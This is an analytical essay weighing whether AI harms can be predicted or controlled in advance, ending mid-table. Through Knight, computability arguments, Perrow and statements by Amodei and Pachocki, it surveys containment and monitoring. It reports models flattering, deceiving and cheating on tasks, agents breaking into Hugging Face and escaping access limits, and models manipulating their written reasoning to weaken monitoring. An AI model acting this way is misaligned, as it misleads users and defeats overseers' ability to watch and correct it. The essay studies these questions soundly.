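# Are some AI harms impossible to predict or control in advance?

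## What it means for a harm to be unpredictable or uncontrollable

Law articles, policy papers and campaign material on artificial intelligence (AI) often make some version of the claim that certain AI products can cause harms nobody can predict or control in advance. The usual examples are biological weapons, nuclear weapons and manipulation of financial markets. Opponents answer that people can foresee these kinds of harm, and that companies and governments can manage them as they manage other dangerous technologies.

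Arbel, Tokson and Lin (2024) argue in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that AI systems acquire abilities nobody programmed, that some of these abilities surprise the developers, and that nobody can currently be certain of the harms or benefits. One of their examples is harmless: ChatGPT turned out to play chess well. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, describes the "rapid and unpredictable progression" of AI, compares its possible power to that of nuclear weapons, and warns that an AI assistant could help non-experts develop biological and chemical weapons. In *Algorithmic Black Swans*, Kolt (2024) groups AI with financial markets and public health as fields where overlooking rare catastrophes has serious consequences.

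These passages support different claims. A surprise at chess is a failure to predict an ability. The nuclear comparison concerns the size of a harm and leaves open whether anyone could predict it. Anyone who warns of market manipulation or an engineered pandemic has already predicted the kind of harm. The claim that some AI harms are impossible to predict or control in advance combines several others, any of which one can accept while rejecting the rest: that nobody can tell what will happen, that nobody can tell when or how often, that nobody can stop or limit it, and that all this would hold however hard people tried.

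### Kind, instance, timing and frequency

A car insurer with 100,000 customers can predict the kind of event to expect next year, a collision, and roughly how many there will be. If each customer has a 5% chance of crashing during the year, and crashes are independent, the total will fall between about 4,860 and 5,140 in 95% of years. The insurer cannot predict which drivers will crash (the instance) or on what day (the timing), but it does not need to, because it sets premiums by the frequency.

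The American economist Frank Knight made the same point in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), using the example of champagne bottles that burst. A producer can't predict which bottles will burst, but the share that does is nearly constant, so the producer treats the loss as a fixed cost and passes it on to customers. Fire insurance likewise replaces an uncertain loss with a fixed cost for the owners of buildings.

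The insurer's calculation fails if many crashes have one cause, such as black ice across the whole region. AI failures can also share a cause. A small number of models underlie applications in health care, finance and education, and a fault in one model can spread to every application that depends on it, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science that drew on more than 100 experts. One fault in ten thousand copies of a model is closer to a single instance than to ten thousand separate faults, from which an analyst could estimate a frequency. A steady record of small accidents is a poor guide to such a shared fault.

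### Risk and uncertainty

Knight used "risk" only for cases in which people know how often each outcome occurs across a group of similar instances, either by calculation, as with dice, or from records, as with fires. He used "uncertainty" for situations too unusual to group in this way. People facing uncertainty may still be able to list the possible outcomes, but in the most extreme cases they cannot, and Knight allowed for events "so revolutionary and unexpected by any one" that failing to foresee them hardly counts as an error of judgement.

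In *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, Fry (2025) argues that laws such as the European Union's AI Act sort AI systems by level of "risk" even though, for some systems, nobody knows either the harms or their probability. The argument is sound for harms that nobody has thought of, but Fry's own examples are mass surveillance, the manipulation of public belief and AI systems that resist shutdown. People have already identified these harms but don't know how often they would occur, so the harms are uncertain but not unimaginable.

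MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* asked experts to estimate how likely harms of this sort were at each level of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. Assuming that companies and governments carry on as they are, the experts gave 18 of 24 areas of risk at least a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years, MIT Sloan reports. "Catastrophic" covered more than a million deaths but also more than $100 billion in financial losses, and a 10 per cent chance of such losses is much less startling than a 10 per cent chance of a million deaths. The figures are based on the experts' judgement, whereas an actuary can calculate the risk of fire from records of past fires. Knight had described how people express an opinion as so many successes in so many trials, and then feel towards it as they would towards any other probability.

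Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, thinks such estimates are usable. He breaks human extinction through AI into three steps: someone builds an extremely capable system, its goals diverge from human ones, and it displaces people as people have displaced other species. Each step has some precedent to estimate from, and multiplying the three probabilities gives the total, provided each one assumes that the earlier steps have happened. The errors multiply too, so if each guess may be three times too high or too low, the product may be wrong by a factor of 27. An estimate that loose can give a regulator reason to believe the danger is above zero, but an insurer could not use it to set a premium.

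### Three meanings of "cannot"

Some predictions are impossible in principle. On the standard account in physics, no measurement can reveal when a particular radioactive atom will decay, although the half-life very precisely predicts what fraction of a large number of atoms will decay in a given time. Other predictions are beyond present methods. Seismologists know which faults produce earthquakes but cannot predict the day one will happen, though nobody has shown that they never will. Still other predictions are possible, but nobody has done the work to make them. Knight imagined two men betting on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn of red and black balls. One knows only the colours and has to treat the chances as even, while the other knows that there are three red balls to each black one. The first man could have learned the ratio by counting the balls.

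After an accident, a harm that nobody looked for is easy to mistake for one that nobody could have predicted, because in both cases there is no record of a warning. The people best placed to judge whether a test would have caught the problem are often those who did not run it, and they have a reason to say that no test would have. In AI, they may also hold the only records. Developers know what data they used, what safety problems arose during development and how a model did on internal tests, and Bengio and colleagues note that much of this stays undisclosed. Developers also have little incentive to look for problems, since, as Kolt observes, they do not bear the consequences of harms that spread thinly across society.

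Hindsight makes almost any disaster look predictable. A fair test is whether someone with the information available at the time and a reasonable budget could have found out about the danger beforehand. Courts assess foreseeability in a similar way, by asking whether a reasonable person in the defendant's place would have expected this kind of harm.

Whether a harm is predictable can change as knowledge grows. *Artificial Intelligence as an Abnormally Dangerous Activity* (2024), which applies to AI a legal test for unusually hazardous activities, notes that nuclear energy also had a reputation for being unpredictable when it was new. That reputation may have reflected the limited knowledge of the time more than the nature of reactors.

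### Control with and without prediction

"Control", like "predict", has several meanings. It can mean prevention, which stops a harm from starting; containment, which limits its spread; or recovery, which repairs the damage. A safeguard is any measure, inside or outside an AI model, that makes a harm less likely or smaller. Engineers tend to use "control" more narrowly. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a research agenda from an international meeting of AI scientists, defines it as monitoring a system after its creation and intervening where needed.

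Harm from a single product can be uncontrollable in one sense but not in another. Some developers publish "open-weight" models, which anyone may download and run. Nobody can recall such a model after release, which permanently rules out one means of containment. That does not determine how well a hospital or a bank could recover from its misuse.

Knight listed control of the future and better prediction as two distinct but closely related ways to deal with uncertainty. Everyday harms show how much the two can differ. In the table, prediction means saying roughly when and where a particular harm will occur, and control means stopping it or keeping it small.

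| | People can stop it or keep it small | People can do little to stop or limit it |
|---|---|---|
| **Someone can say roughly when and where** | Water pipes freeze on a night of forecast frost; the owner can drain them that afternoon | Colds go round a nursery every winter |
| **Nobody can say when or where** | An appliance short-circuits; the circuit breaker cuts the current | A false rumour about a neighbour catches on |

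A publication from the American Enterprise Institute gives three conditions for managing a harm: defining it, detecting it, and designing an instrument that prevents or softens it. The circuit breaker meets all three for short circuits, which do no damage in most homes even though nobody forecasts them. Its designer knew what kind of harm to guard against, but not where or when each short circuit would happen.

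Evidence that nobody can foresee the particular event therefore only places an AI harm in the lower row of the table. To place it in the lower right-hand cell, an argument has to show that definition, detection or design fails as well. That argument is strongest for harms of an unknown kind, because nobody can define them in advance. Howell (2024) argues in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty* that rules based on risk management cannot prevent harm from outcomes that nobody could know beforehand, and suggests insurance arrangements to deal with the consequences. Insurance could still help people recover from harms that cannot be prevented, but insurers ordinarily set premiums by how often losses occur, and under uncertainty that frequency is unknown.

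### How an AI product comes about

Programmers write ordinary software line by line, and when it fails they can look for the line at fault. To make an AI model, developers instead set up a network of simple calculating units, joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights, and run an enormous number of examples of text, images or sound through it. When the output is wrong, an algorithm shifts the weights a little to make it less wrong. This first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Further training then refines the result, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer.

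Developers choose the training data, the objective and the rewards, but they don't directly specify the abilities a model learns. The objective also only approximates what they want. For example, a language model may be trained to predict the next word of a text, while its developers want it to be helpful and accurate, and these aims only partly overlap.

A harm may come from an AI model, from the software around it, or from how someone uses the whole product. GPT-5, for example, is a model from OpenAI, while ChatGPT is a product that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software, which can include filters for harmful content. An agent is a model with tools and a goal, such as a web browser and an instruction to book a trip. It takes many steps without a person approving each one.

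An evaluation is a test in which people give a model tasks and score the results. It may measure capability, which is what the model can do when directed to, or propensity, which is how often under given conditions the model does something it can do. For example, a model might be able to invent a legal case but do so in one answer out of ten thousand. For misuse, the useful measure is uplift, which is how much better people do a task with the AI system than with their other resources, such as a search engine.

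### What the evidence does not yet cover

Bengio and colleagues write that developers "cannot always predict" what behaviours will emerge when they train new models, which is more guarded than the claim that nobody ever can. Developers also cannot give robust, quantified assurances that a system will avoid a particular harmful behaviour, as makers in mature safety-critical industries often must. They still face largely what Knight called uncertainty, rather than the risk an engineer deals with when certifying an aircraft part.

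Researchers also often cannot explain how a model gets from a given input to a given output, because the model spreads what it represents over billions or trillions of numbers. The available techniques for examining a model's internals rely on strong simplifications and can mislead.

The evaluation gap is the difference between what tests show before release and what happens in use. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers tuned language models to sound warm. The tuned models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on standard tests as more reliable models. Some models can also tell a test from real use, which makes their test results weaker evidence of how they will behave after release. Failing to find a danger does not show that the danger is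 low, and how much testing it takes to catch rare behaviour is partly a statistical question.

Other gaps come from limited disclosure and record-keeping. The public knows little about how companies develop, safeguard and test most advanced models, and least about systems that companies use only internally. Bengio and colleagues accept that trade secrets justify some of this secrecy. Many cases of AI-assisted fraud and blackmail have been documented, but there are few systematic figures on how common or severe they are.

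Most of these gaps are fixable. Better science might close the gaps in explanation and assurance, and companies and governments could narrow the gaps in disclosure and incident records with methods they already have. The closest thing to a limit in principle is that testing before release cannot anticipate every future failure, because a general-purpose system has too many possible uses to list. Even with that limit, people could still foresee many failures.

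### Where the positions part

Uncertainty about AI harms can support different policies. Tokson concludes from it that governments should take precautions, choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. Howell concludes that some harm is inevitable while society learns, and prefers rules for particular uses, combined with ways to redress harm. Bengio and colleagues call the underlying difficulty the "evidence dilemma", because early action may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for firm evidence may leave society exposed.

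The disagreement depends partly on how precise a prediction must be to be useful. Much of what people call unpredictable is manageable if developers can build a safeguard knowing only the kind of harm, but much less is if they must also know the route, the moment or the frequency. Other questions are factual. Can developers forecast a new model's abilities before training it, and can tests find its rare behaviours before the public does? When AI systems have done damage, did the people responsible have no way of knowing, or did they fail to do work they could have done? In markets, biology and nuclear weapons, how much of the danger comes from the AI system, and how much can banks, laboratories and armed forces stop at a later step, whatever the system does? There is also the question of who bears the burden of proof when nobody can quantify a harm. Should the company have to justify releasing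 the product, or should the people who want to hold it back have to justify that?

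## The case that some harms cannot be predicted or controlled beforehand

There are four main arguments that some AI harms cannot be predicted or controlled in advance. The first relies on a theorem about computer programs, the second on the difficulty of guessing what a more capable opponent will do, and the third on the way accidents happen in complicated machinery. For the fourth, supporters in 2026 could quote senior people at the companies that build the most capable models, who wrote openly that they do not fully understand those models. Each argument establishes something, but usually less than its supporters conclude from it.

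### The proof that no program can check every program

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argues that no procedure could reliably stop a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, from harming people. The argument builds on a result about the "halting problem" that the mathematician Alan Turing proved in 1936. The problem is to find one procedure that can always tell correctly whether a program will stop or run for ever, whatever the program and its input.

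No procedure can correctly predict, for every program, whether it will stop or run for ever. If one existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the procedure on its own code and then does the opposite of what the procedure predicts. If the procedure predicted that this program would stop, the program would run for ever, and vice versa, so the prediction would be wrong in either case.

Alfonseca and colleagues carry the result over to harm in a few steps.

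1. Suppose that someone has a perfect harm test. Given any program and any input, it always finishes and correctly answers whether running the program would harm people.
2. Take any program T, with any input, and ask whether T stops.
3. Write a new program that first runs T, sealed off from the outside world so that it cannot hurt anyone, and then does something certain to harm people.
4. If T stops, the new program goes on to do the harm. If T never stops, the new program never gets that far.
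5. Applied to the new program, the harm test therefore reveals whether T stops. Since T could be any program, the test would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. So there is no perfect harm test.

For example, suppose T checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach conjectured in 1742 that no such number exists. By 2014 mathematicians had checked every even number up to 4 × 10^18 without finding one, but checking more numbers can never show that T will run forever. A perfect harm test would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture by a fixed routine, along with every other question that can be put in this form.

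Alfonseca and colleagues extend the proof from programs in general to superintelligent machines by assuming that such a machine could run any program, on data as complicated as the state of the world. Checking the machine would then mean checking every program, so nobody could compute a way to contain it.

The proof is valid, but its conclusion depends on how the paper defines "contain". In the paper, a control strategy must stop the machine whenever there is reason to predict harm and let it act otherwise. A strategy that blocks every harmful action but also some harmless ones does not meet this definition, although most people would be glad to have it. A checker can avoid ever approving a harmful program if it may reject any program whose safety it cannot determine. It will then also reject some harmless programs, a limit stated in the title of *No finite rulebook can certify every safe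 program* (2026).

The proof also rules out only a test that works for all programs. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, compares this with mathematics, where no procedure can prove or disprove every statement, but Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then ends is predictable. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who is pessimistic about controlling AI, wrote in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that the proof succeeds "only for arbitrary programs".

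One of the examples that Alfonseca and colleagues chose has since shown that a problem with no general method of solution can still be solved in a particular case. A "busy beaver" is the program that writes the most before stopping, among all programs of a given size for a very simple imaginary computer. No procedure can identify busy beavers of every size, and in 2021 nobody knew whether the best program found with five internal states, which runs for 47,176,870 steps, was the busy beaver of that size. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge proved that it was, using different methods for different families of programs and checking the proof by computer. Larger sizes are far harder.

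Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge significant limits to their argument. The 2016 preprint of *Superintelligence cannot be contained* described containment as impossible in principle, while the 2021 abstract applies this only to "total containment". The later version also adds a passage on approximate solutions, which concludes that the error rate in deciding whether a machine is harmful could at best be made arbitrarily small, but not zero. Aircraft certification also tolerates a tiny probability of failure. The same theorem applies to phone apps, so nobody can prove that opening one will not lead to the launch of nuclear missiles, yet people reasonably use their phones. Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that such confidence would be justified with a superintelligence, but they accept that this question cannot be answered with computability theory.

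Researchers still disagree about whether anyone can build a useful and very capable AI that is also checkable. Engineers do prove properties of restricted kinds of software, such as train scheduling systems. Alfonseca and colleagues think an AI meant to help with epidemics or climate change could not work under such restrictions. CSER replies that developers could design an AI not to run arbitrary programs, and that real problems rarely call for them. Today's products give some support to each side. AI agents already write and run their own code, and nobody can verify a large model the way engineers verify a signalling system. But these facts are about how companies now build AI and do not follow from the theorem.

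### Replies from 2025 and 2026

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept that no program can determine whether an arbitrary AI will always behave acceptably. They want developers instead to build systems from parts with proven properties and ensure that these systems always halt.

An ordinary neural network does a fixed number of calculations for each input, so it always stops. If inputs have a fixed length, there are finitely many, but still too many to test in practice. There are about 10^301 possible inputs of 1,000 bits, the length of about 125 characters of plain text. In their preprint, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), Melo and colleagues therefore prefer a filter, a second program that judges each output and replaces an unacceptable one with a harmless default.

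Such a filter works without predicting what the model will do, just as a circuit breaker works without predicting short circuits. Someone still has to specify what counts as unacceptable, which Melo and colleagues call the main difficulty. Their guarantee also covers only single outputs. When a model runs in a loop, as an agent does, each step may pass the filter even though the whole sequence does damage. They propose making the agent stop after a limited number of steps, so that its behaviour can in principle be checked, though it may still be harmful.

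Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, answers that restricting AI to finite machines that stop only replaces one difficulty with another. In principle, one can check any fixed, finite system by going through all its states, but there may be too many to examine. Chess, for example, has about 10^44 positions, more than any computer could check. An AI that rewrites itself also does not stay fixed, and Gumbau Mezquita proves that no algorithm can always determine whether a system that is safe now will still be safe after its next change to itself. Appointing a second AI as supervisor does not solve this, because a supervisor capable of fully checking the first would itself need checking.

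This result has the same limit as the one from 2021. Gumbau Mezquita assumes the system can change itself in any way a computer can carry out. A developer could permit only changes that come with a proof of safety, or keep each new version switched off until testers have examined it. Gumbau Mezquita counts such restrictions as a sacrifice of generality, which may be right, but many buyers would accept a less general product. Gumbau Mezquita also states that self-modifying systems need not be unsafe.

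*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026) draws a much stronger conclusion from the same mathematics, arguing from Turing's and Kurt Gödel's theorems that any sufficiently powerful AI will behave unpredictably. But as CSER's example of the one-line program suggests, the lack of a general method for predicting programs does not make any particular program unpredictable.

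### Agents more capable than their overseers

In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) reaches a similar conclusion without computability theory. He defines unpredictability as our inability to "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions an intelligent system will take, even if we know its final goals. In his proof, a person who could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions could also make the same decisions, and so would be as intelligent as it. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person, so nobody can predict its decisions.

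The weak step in the proof is the inference that anyone who can predict a system's decisions must be as intelligent as the system. Someone with a copy of the system can predict its decisions by running the copy in isolation first, if the inputs are the same and the system involves no randomness. The person and the copy together are as intelligent as the system, but if the copy's intelligence counts, the argument sets no limit on what people with good tools can predict. Even without a copy, a less intelligent predictor can foresee some decisions. For example, a chess beginner can predict a grandmaster's move when the grandmaster is in check and has only one legal move. The proof therefore shows at most that a less capable overseer, working unaided, will fail to predict some decisions.

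Yampolskiy limits his claim by accepting that statistical prediction can do better than chance. His example is the chess computer Deep Blue. Its developers could not predict each move it would make, but they could predict that it would try to win, and it did. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Yampolskiy quotes, pointed out in 2008 that the more capable we believe an agent is, the less sure we are of its moves and the surer we are that it will reach its goal.

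This is a good answer to the claim that we can know nothing about a more capable agent, but it offers little reassurance about safety. The rules of chess limit how a program can win, and no move damages anything outside the game. An agent in the world has many more ways to reach its goal, and Yampolskiy argues that most of them are unsafe or have bad side effects. Someone who knows only that the agent will succeed does not know what damage it will do along the way. Deep Blue's human opponent could also have predicted that he would lose, so the prediction that a capable agent will probably reach its goal is reassuring only if we share that goal.

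Other replies that Yampolskiy collects suggest more useful things to predict. The philosopher Nick Bostrom observed that the people who build a superintelligence can influence its values, which would largely determine what the world looks like afterwards. The physicist Michael Nielsen suggested ruling out outcomes that the laws of physics forbid. Companies can apply a modest version of Nielsen's idea by limiting an agent's access. If an agent has no way to move money, its operator does not have to predict how it might lose the money. This works as long as the agent cannot get round the restriction.

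Yampolskiy concludes that AI will never be 100% safe, but that people can make it safer because they can predict some of what it will do. Few makers of any product promise complete safety, so his conclusion sets AI apart less than his paper's title suggests.

### Accidents in complex systems

*Normal Accidents* (1984), by the American sociologist Charles Perrow, grew out of his study of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. The pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but maintenance workers had left the valves for those pumps closed. As pressure in the reactor rose, a relief valve opened and then stuck open. A light on the control panel suggested that the valve had closed, because the light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Cooling water escaped, the operators misread their instruments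 and cut back the emergency supply, and part of the reactor core melted.

None of these faults was remarkable alone. Perrow blamed two properties of the plant. The first, interactive complexity, meant that its parts affected one another in ways its designers had not planned and its operators could not see. The second, tight coupling, meant that events followed one another so quickly, and with so little slack, that nobody could step in to stop them. He called serious accidents in systems with both properties "normal", meaning that people should expect them sooner or later, even if they are rare. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so staff usually have time to fix a timetabling mistake. A dam is tightly coupled but simple enough for engineers to know what to watch. Adding safety devices does not always help, because each is another part that can interact with the rest, as the relief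 valve and its light did.

Perrow's theory predicts which kind of system will have accidents, but not which faults will combine to cause one, or when. Even the combination may be easier to foresee than it seems afterwards. The presidential commission on Three Mile Island found that a relief valve had stuck open in 1977 at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, and that operators there had also cut back the emergency cooling too early. An engineer at the manufacturer had foreseen much of what went wrong and urged the company to send its customers new instructions, but it had not done so by the time of the accident.

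AI products differ greatly in how tightly coupled they are. Someone who reads an assistant's draft letter the next morning has plenty of time to catch a mistake, but there may be no time when several companies' agents respond to one another within seconds. Companies can loosen the coupling with delays, spending limits or human approval for certain steps, but each makes the product slower, and customers are often paying for speed.

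Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, extends the argument from machinery to society. Like Fry, he objects that laws sorting AI systems by level of risk depend on a known list of harms, and he adds that they don't account for how the rules change what they regulate. He argues that harm often emerges from the interaction of models, companies, users and the rules themselves, even when none of them is a problem alone. For instance, a firm may split a high-risk system into modules to stay below a legal threshold, or shift the risk to its customers. The harm then occurs where regulators are not looking, while records of compliance improve.

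Paz is persuasive that a list of harms drawn up in advance will be incomplete, but he goes too far in suggesting that better risk assessment cannot help with the underlying problem. He calls the displacement of harm "a predictable failure mode", so regulators can foresee this kind of failure and check for it. He also recommends that, before adopting a rule, regulators simulate how companies will respond to it, to reveal unintended consequences. Simulation is also a way to anticipate harm, even if it won't show which firm will evade the rule or when.

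The legal scholar Noam Kolt describes "algorithmic black swans", which are also harms to society as a whole. He takes the term "black swan" from the essayist Nassim Taleb, who uses it for an event that nothing in past experience pointed to, that has an extreme impact, and that people find easy to explain afterwards. Kolt argues that AI is likely to produce such events because its progress is hard to predict. Larger models and more data have suddenly brought new abilities, and he expects some harms to appear just as suddenly.

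Whether an event is a black swan depends on what the observer already knows. Black swans surprised European naturalists but not the people who already lived in Australia. Kolt gives the COVID-19 pandemic as an example, but epidemiologists had warned of a pandemic for years, and he acknowledges in a footnote that Taleb objected to calling it a black swan. Kolt also names many of the AI harms he fears, and his first principle for regulators, anticipation, would make little sense if nobody could anticipate anything. His argument is best read as a warning about extreme events that are hard to predict and easy to neglect.

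### What developers say about their own models

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that there is ample evidence that AI systems are "unpredictable and difficult to control", and compared training them to growing something rather than building it. He described the growth of their capabilities as smooth and predictable, but their tendencies surprise developers. Models have flattered users, deceived them, and cheated on tasks. Developers can fix any one cause once they know about it, but Amodei suspects that the training process contains a vast number of them, some of which may become evident only when it is too late. He also doubts that several AI systems could keep each other in check, because companies use similar training methods, which may all fail in the same way.

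Yet Amodei rejects the view that disaster can be shown from first principles to be inevitable, or even probable. People who hold it, he writes, mistake a vague argument about incentives for a proof. His reasoning also implies that if nobody can predict how a trained model will behave, nobody can be sure that it will seek power. He proposes reducing the danger by training models on a written set of values, examining their internal workings, monitoring them in use, and passing laws, starting with disclosure rules. He calls the odds of overcoming the risks "good".

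Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, sounded less confident eight months later. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) wrote that AI is "grown more than designed" and that large training runs are experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people who run them. The main difficulty he described was generalisation, or how a model applies what it learned in training to new situations. OpenAI has no satisfactory theory of generalisation and thinks it is unlikely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. His example was the agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. They obeyed one limit, against manipulating people to gain access, but took other actions that went against the spirit of their training.

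Without such a theory, OpenAI has relied mainly on reading the reasoning its models write out before they answer or act. Pachocki reports that this is becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use, are getting better at manipulating their reasoning, and can do more without writing anything down. He also says they are becoming superhuman at breaking into and out of computer systems, which makes it riskier to rely on limiting an agent's access. He thinks the problems with monitoring may be solvable, but that no company has solved them well enough to keep scaling up at maximum speed for much longer. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has shared safety standards.

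Both men work for companies that could gain from such warnings. *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* (2026) ("We must not let Silicon Valley's 'AI brake' talk scare us"), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, argues that mandatory standards and outside audits would entrench the leading companies' position in law, and that a country trying to catch up never will if it slows down. It also objects to the word "grown". People choose the data and the training objective and can switch the training off, so the commentator thinks the word shifts responsibility away from them. The commentator adds that people may still be able to control a system that nobody can explain. The commentator also has an interest in the debate, since the piece urges China to keep up its pace.

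The timing of Pachocki's essay invites the same suspicion. Constantin (2026) noted in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* that it appeared on the day OpenAI reported that its agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day worked by a human. Published together, the essay and the figure serve as both a warning and an advertisement. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI also stressed that people still set its research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or release systems. The company can therefore choose to slow down even if it doesn't fully understand its models.

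The statements may be true even if the companies have a motive to exaggerate, and some serve the companies' interests less than others. A call for mandatory standards could help a market leader. Pachocki's admission that his company's main method of monitoring is getting weaker is more credible because it gives customers and regulators a reason to worry, although he gives no figures for the decline. The admissions also make it harder for either company to argue later that nobody could have known of the danger.

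### What better engineering could change

The four arguments differ in whether they concern prediction or control, and in how far engineers could weaken them.

| Argument | Prediction or control? | Would it survive better engineering? |
|---|---|---|
| No program can check every program | Prediction. It affects control only where a safeguard has to wait for a perfect verdict | The theorem would. Developers can avoid the problem by building systems that are easier to check, or by refusing what they cannot check |
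| Overseers cannot foresee every action of a more capable agent | Prediction of the instance, not of the kind of harm or the likely outcome | Yes, for overseers without equally capable tools. Limits on access would still reduce the harm |
| Complex, tightly coupled systems have accidents | Both. Nobody foresees the combination of faults, and there is too little time to contain it | Partly. Looser coupling helps, but extra safeguards can add complexity |
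| Developers do not fully understand their models | Both. They cannot be sure how a model will act, and their monitoring is weakening | Perhaps not. It describes the science of 2026 and sets no permanent limit |

The limits that no engineering can remove apply to an agent that books restaurants as much as to one that designs viruses, so they cannot show that a particular product is dangerous. The developers' account is much more relevant to products now on sale, and it could become more or less worrying as the technology changes. Pachocki hopes to make models easier to monitor, but he warns that progress in alignment, the work of getting models to act as people intend, may not stay far enough ahead of progress in their general intelligence.

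## The case that AI harms can be foreseen and managed

People who think AI harms are manageable argue that the main kinds of harm are familiar, and that a lot has to happen between the training of a model and an injury to someone. People can step in at many points along the way, often without knowing what the model will do. Airlines, drug companies and power station operators learned to manage dangerous technology in much the same way. This argument does not require anyone to predict harms in detail, and it is more persuasive without that claim.

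### AI as "normal technology"

The best-known statement of this view is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They do not mean that it is minor, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

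Narayanan and Kapoor's argument starts from the delay between AI gaining an ability and that ability affecting society, which they expect to last decades. After researchers invent a method, companies have to build products with it, people have to learn to use the products, and organisations and laws have to adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier reviewed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting which defendants will reoffend, and found that most relied on statistical techniques that were decades old. Safety is one reason for the delay. A tool from the software company Epic for predicting sepsis seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. This example is awkward for their argument, though, because the failure was discovered only after hospitals had started using the tool.

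Narayanan and Kapoor also separate intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that many limits on an AI system lie outside it, so it could not remove them by improving its own design. Operators rely on the same idea when they give an agent no way to move money. Such limits work only if the agent can't get past them, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face got past theirs.

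To prevent accidents, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend regular audits, and monitoring that calls in a person when a system behaves unexpectedly. They think that if every action required human approval, either people would approve actions without properly checking them or the system would lose out to a less safe competitor. The guide says that keeping control of AI in these ways does not seem particularly hard. Pachocki later admitted that OpenAI's main method of monitoring is weakening, which counts against that confidence.

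Their approach to misuse dates from *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), which uses the example of phishing, in which attackers send deceptive emails to get people to click a link or open an attachment. The email may be an ordinary reminder about a deadline. The harmful part is the web page or attachment, which the model writing the email has no access to. So the only way to guarantee that a model never writes a phishing email is to have it refuse to write any emails. Filters at the receiving end can check the link no matter who or what wrote the message, so nobody has to predict which model the attacker will use. Eric Rescorla (2026), who writes on internet security, likewise considers it impractical to prevent misuse by sophisticated users.

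The argument has exceptions, and Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge some of them. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so the model should refuse to make them. A company that hosts its own model can also review hundreds of requests from one account, which reveal more about a user's intentions than a single request does. Defences outside the model also need somewhere to operate. Servers can scan email, but a cloned voice on the telephone may reach its victim unchecked.

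Narayanan and Kapoor are themselves sceptical about prediction. The guide describes unpredictable social effects as typical of powerful technologies, from cars to social media. Most observers did not expect flattering chatbots to harm some people, while many predicted AI manipulation of elections that had not happened by 2025. People had foreseen that chatbots might affect mental health, but not what form the effects would take or how to avoid them. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want institutions that can respond well to surprises, an ability they call resilience.

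### What changed in 2026

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) revised the position. They call advanced AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they still think that people and organisations will set the pace of change. They say that many AI chief executives, and some of the industry's strongest critics, instead expect superintelligence to overcome these human and organisational limits. Others, they say, treat existing professions and rules as fixed and try to limit the use of AI.

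The 2025 essay had already compared AI to electricity, so calling it transformative is less of a change than it sounds. The treatment of AI systems that do AI research has changed more. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor gave this possibility little space because they thought obstacles outside the systems would remain. However, a note in the guide says their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI begins to improve itself. Kapoor and colleagues now plan to test regularly whether agents can carry out open-ended research, as an early warning. The agents fell short in the first tests, and expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers.

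Kapoor and colleagues also sound less satisfied with the world's defences than Narayanan did in slides for a 2025 World Bank conference, where he wrote of catastrophic risks, "We have work to do but we're on track." In their 2026 essay, they call resilience the most neglected defence and say it must become central.

The revised position contains a tension, because obstacles to the spread of AI delay harms as well as benefits, and Kapoor and colleagues want to remove some of those obstacles. They ask, for example, whether drug testing could be faster. A shorter trial would bring a good drug to patients sooner but would leave less time for side effects to appear.

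### What past incidents reveal

In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, Hoffmann (2025) studied how AI had hurt people. She drew on the AI Incident Database, a non-profit collection of more than 1,200 harms and near misses. She identified six pathways to harm from more than 200 of these incidents that CSET had examined closely, then checked the pathways against a random sample of 200 incidents.

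| Pathway | How the harm comes about | Example |
|---|---|---|
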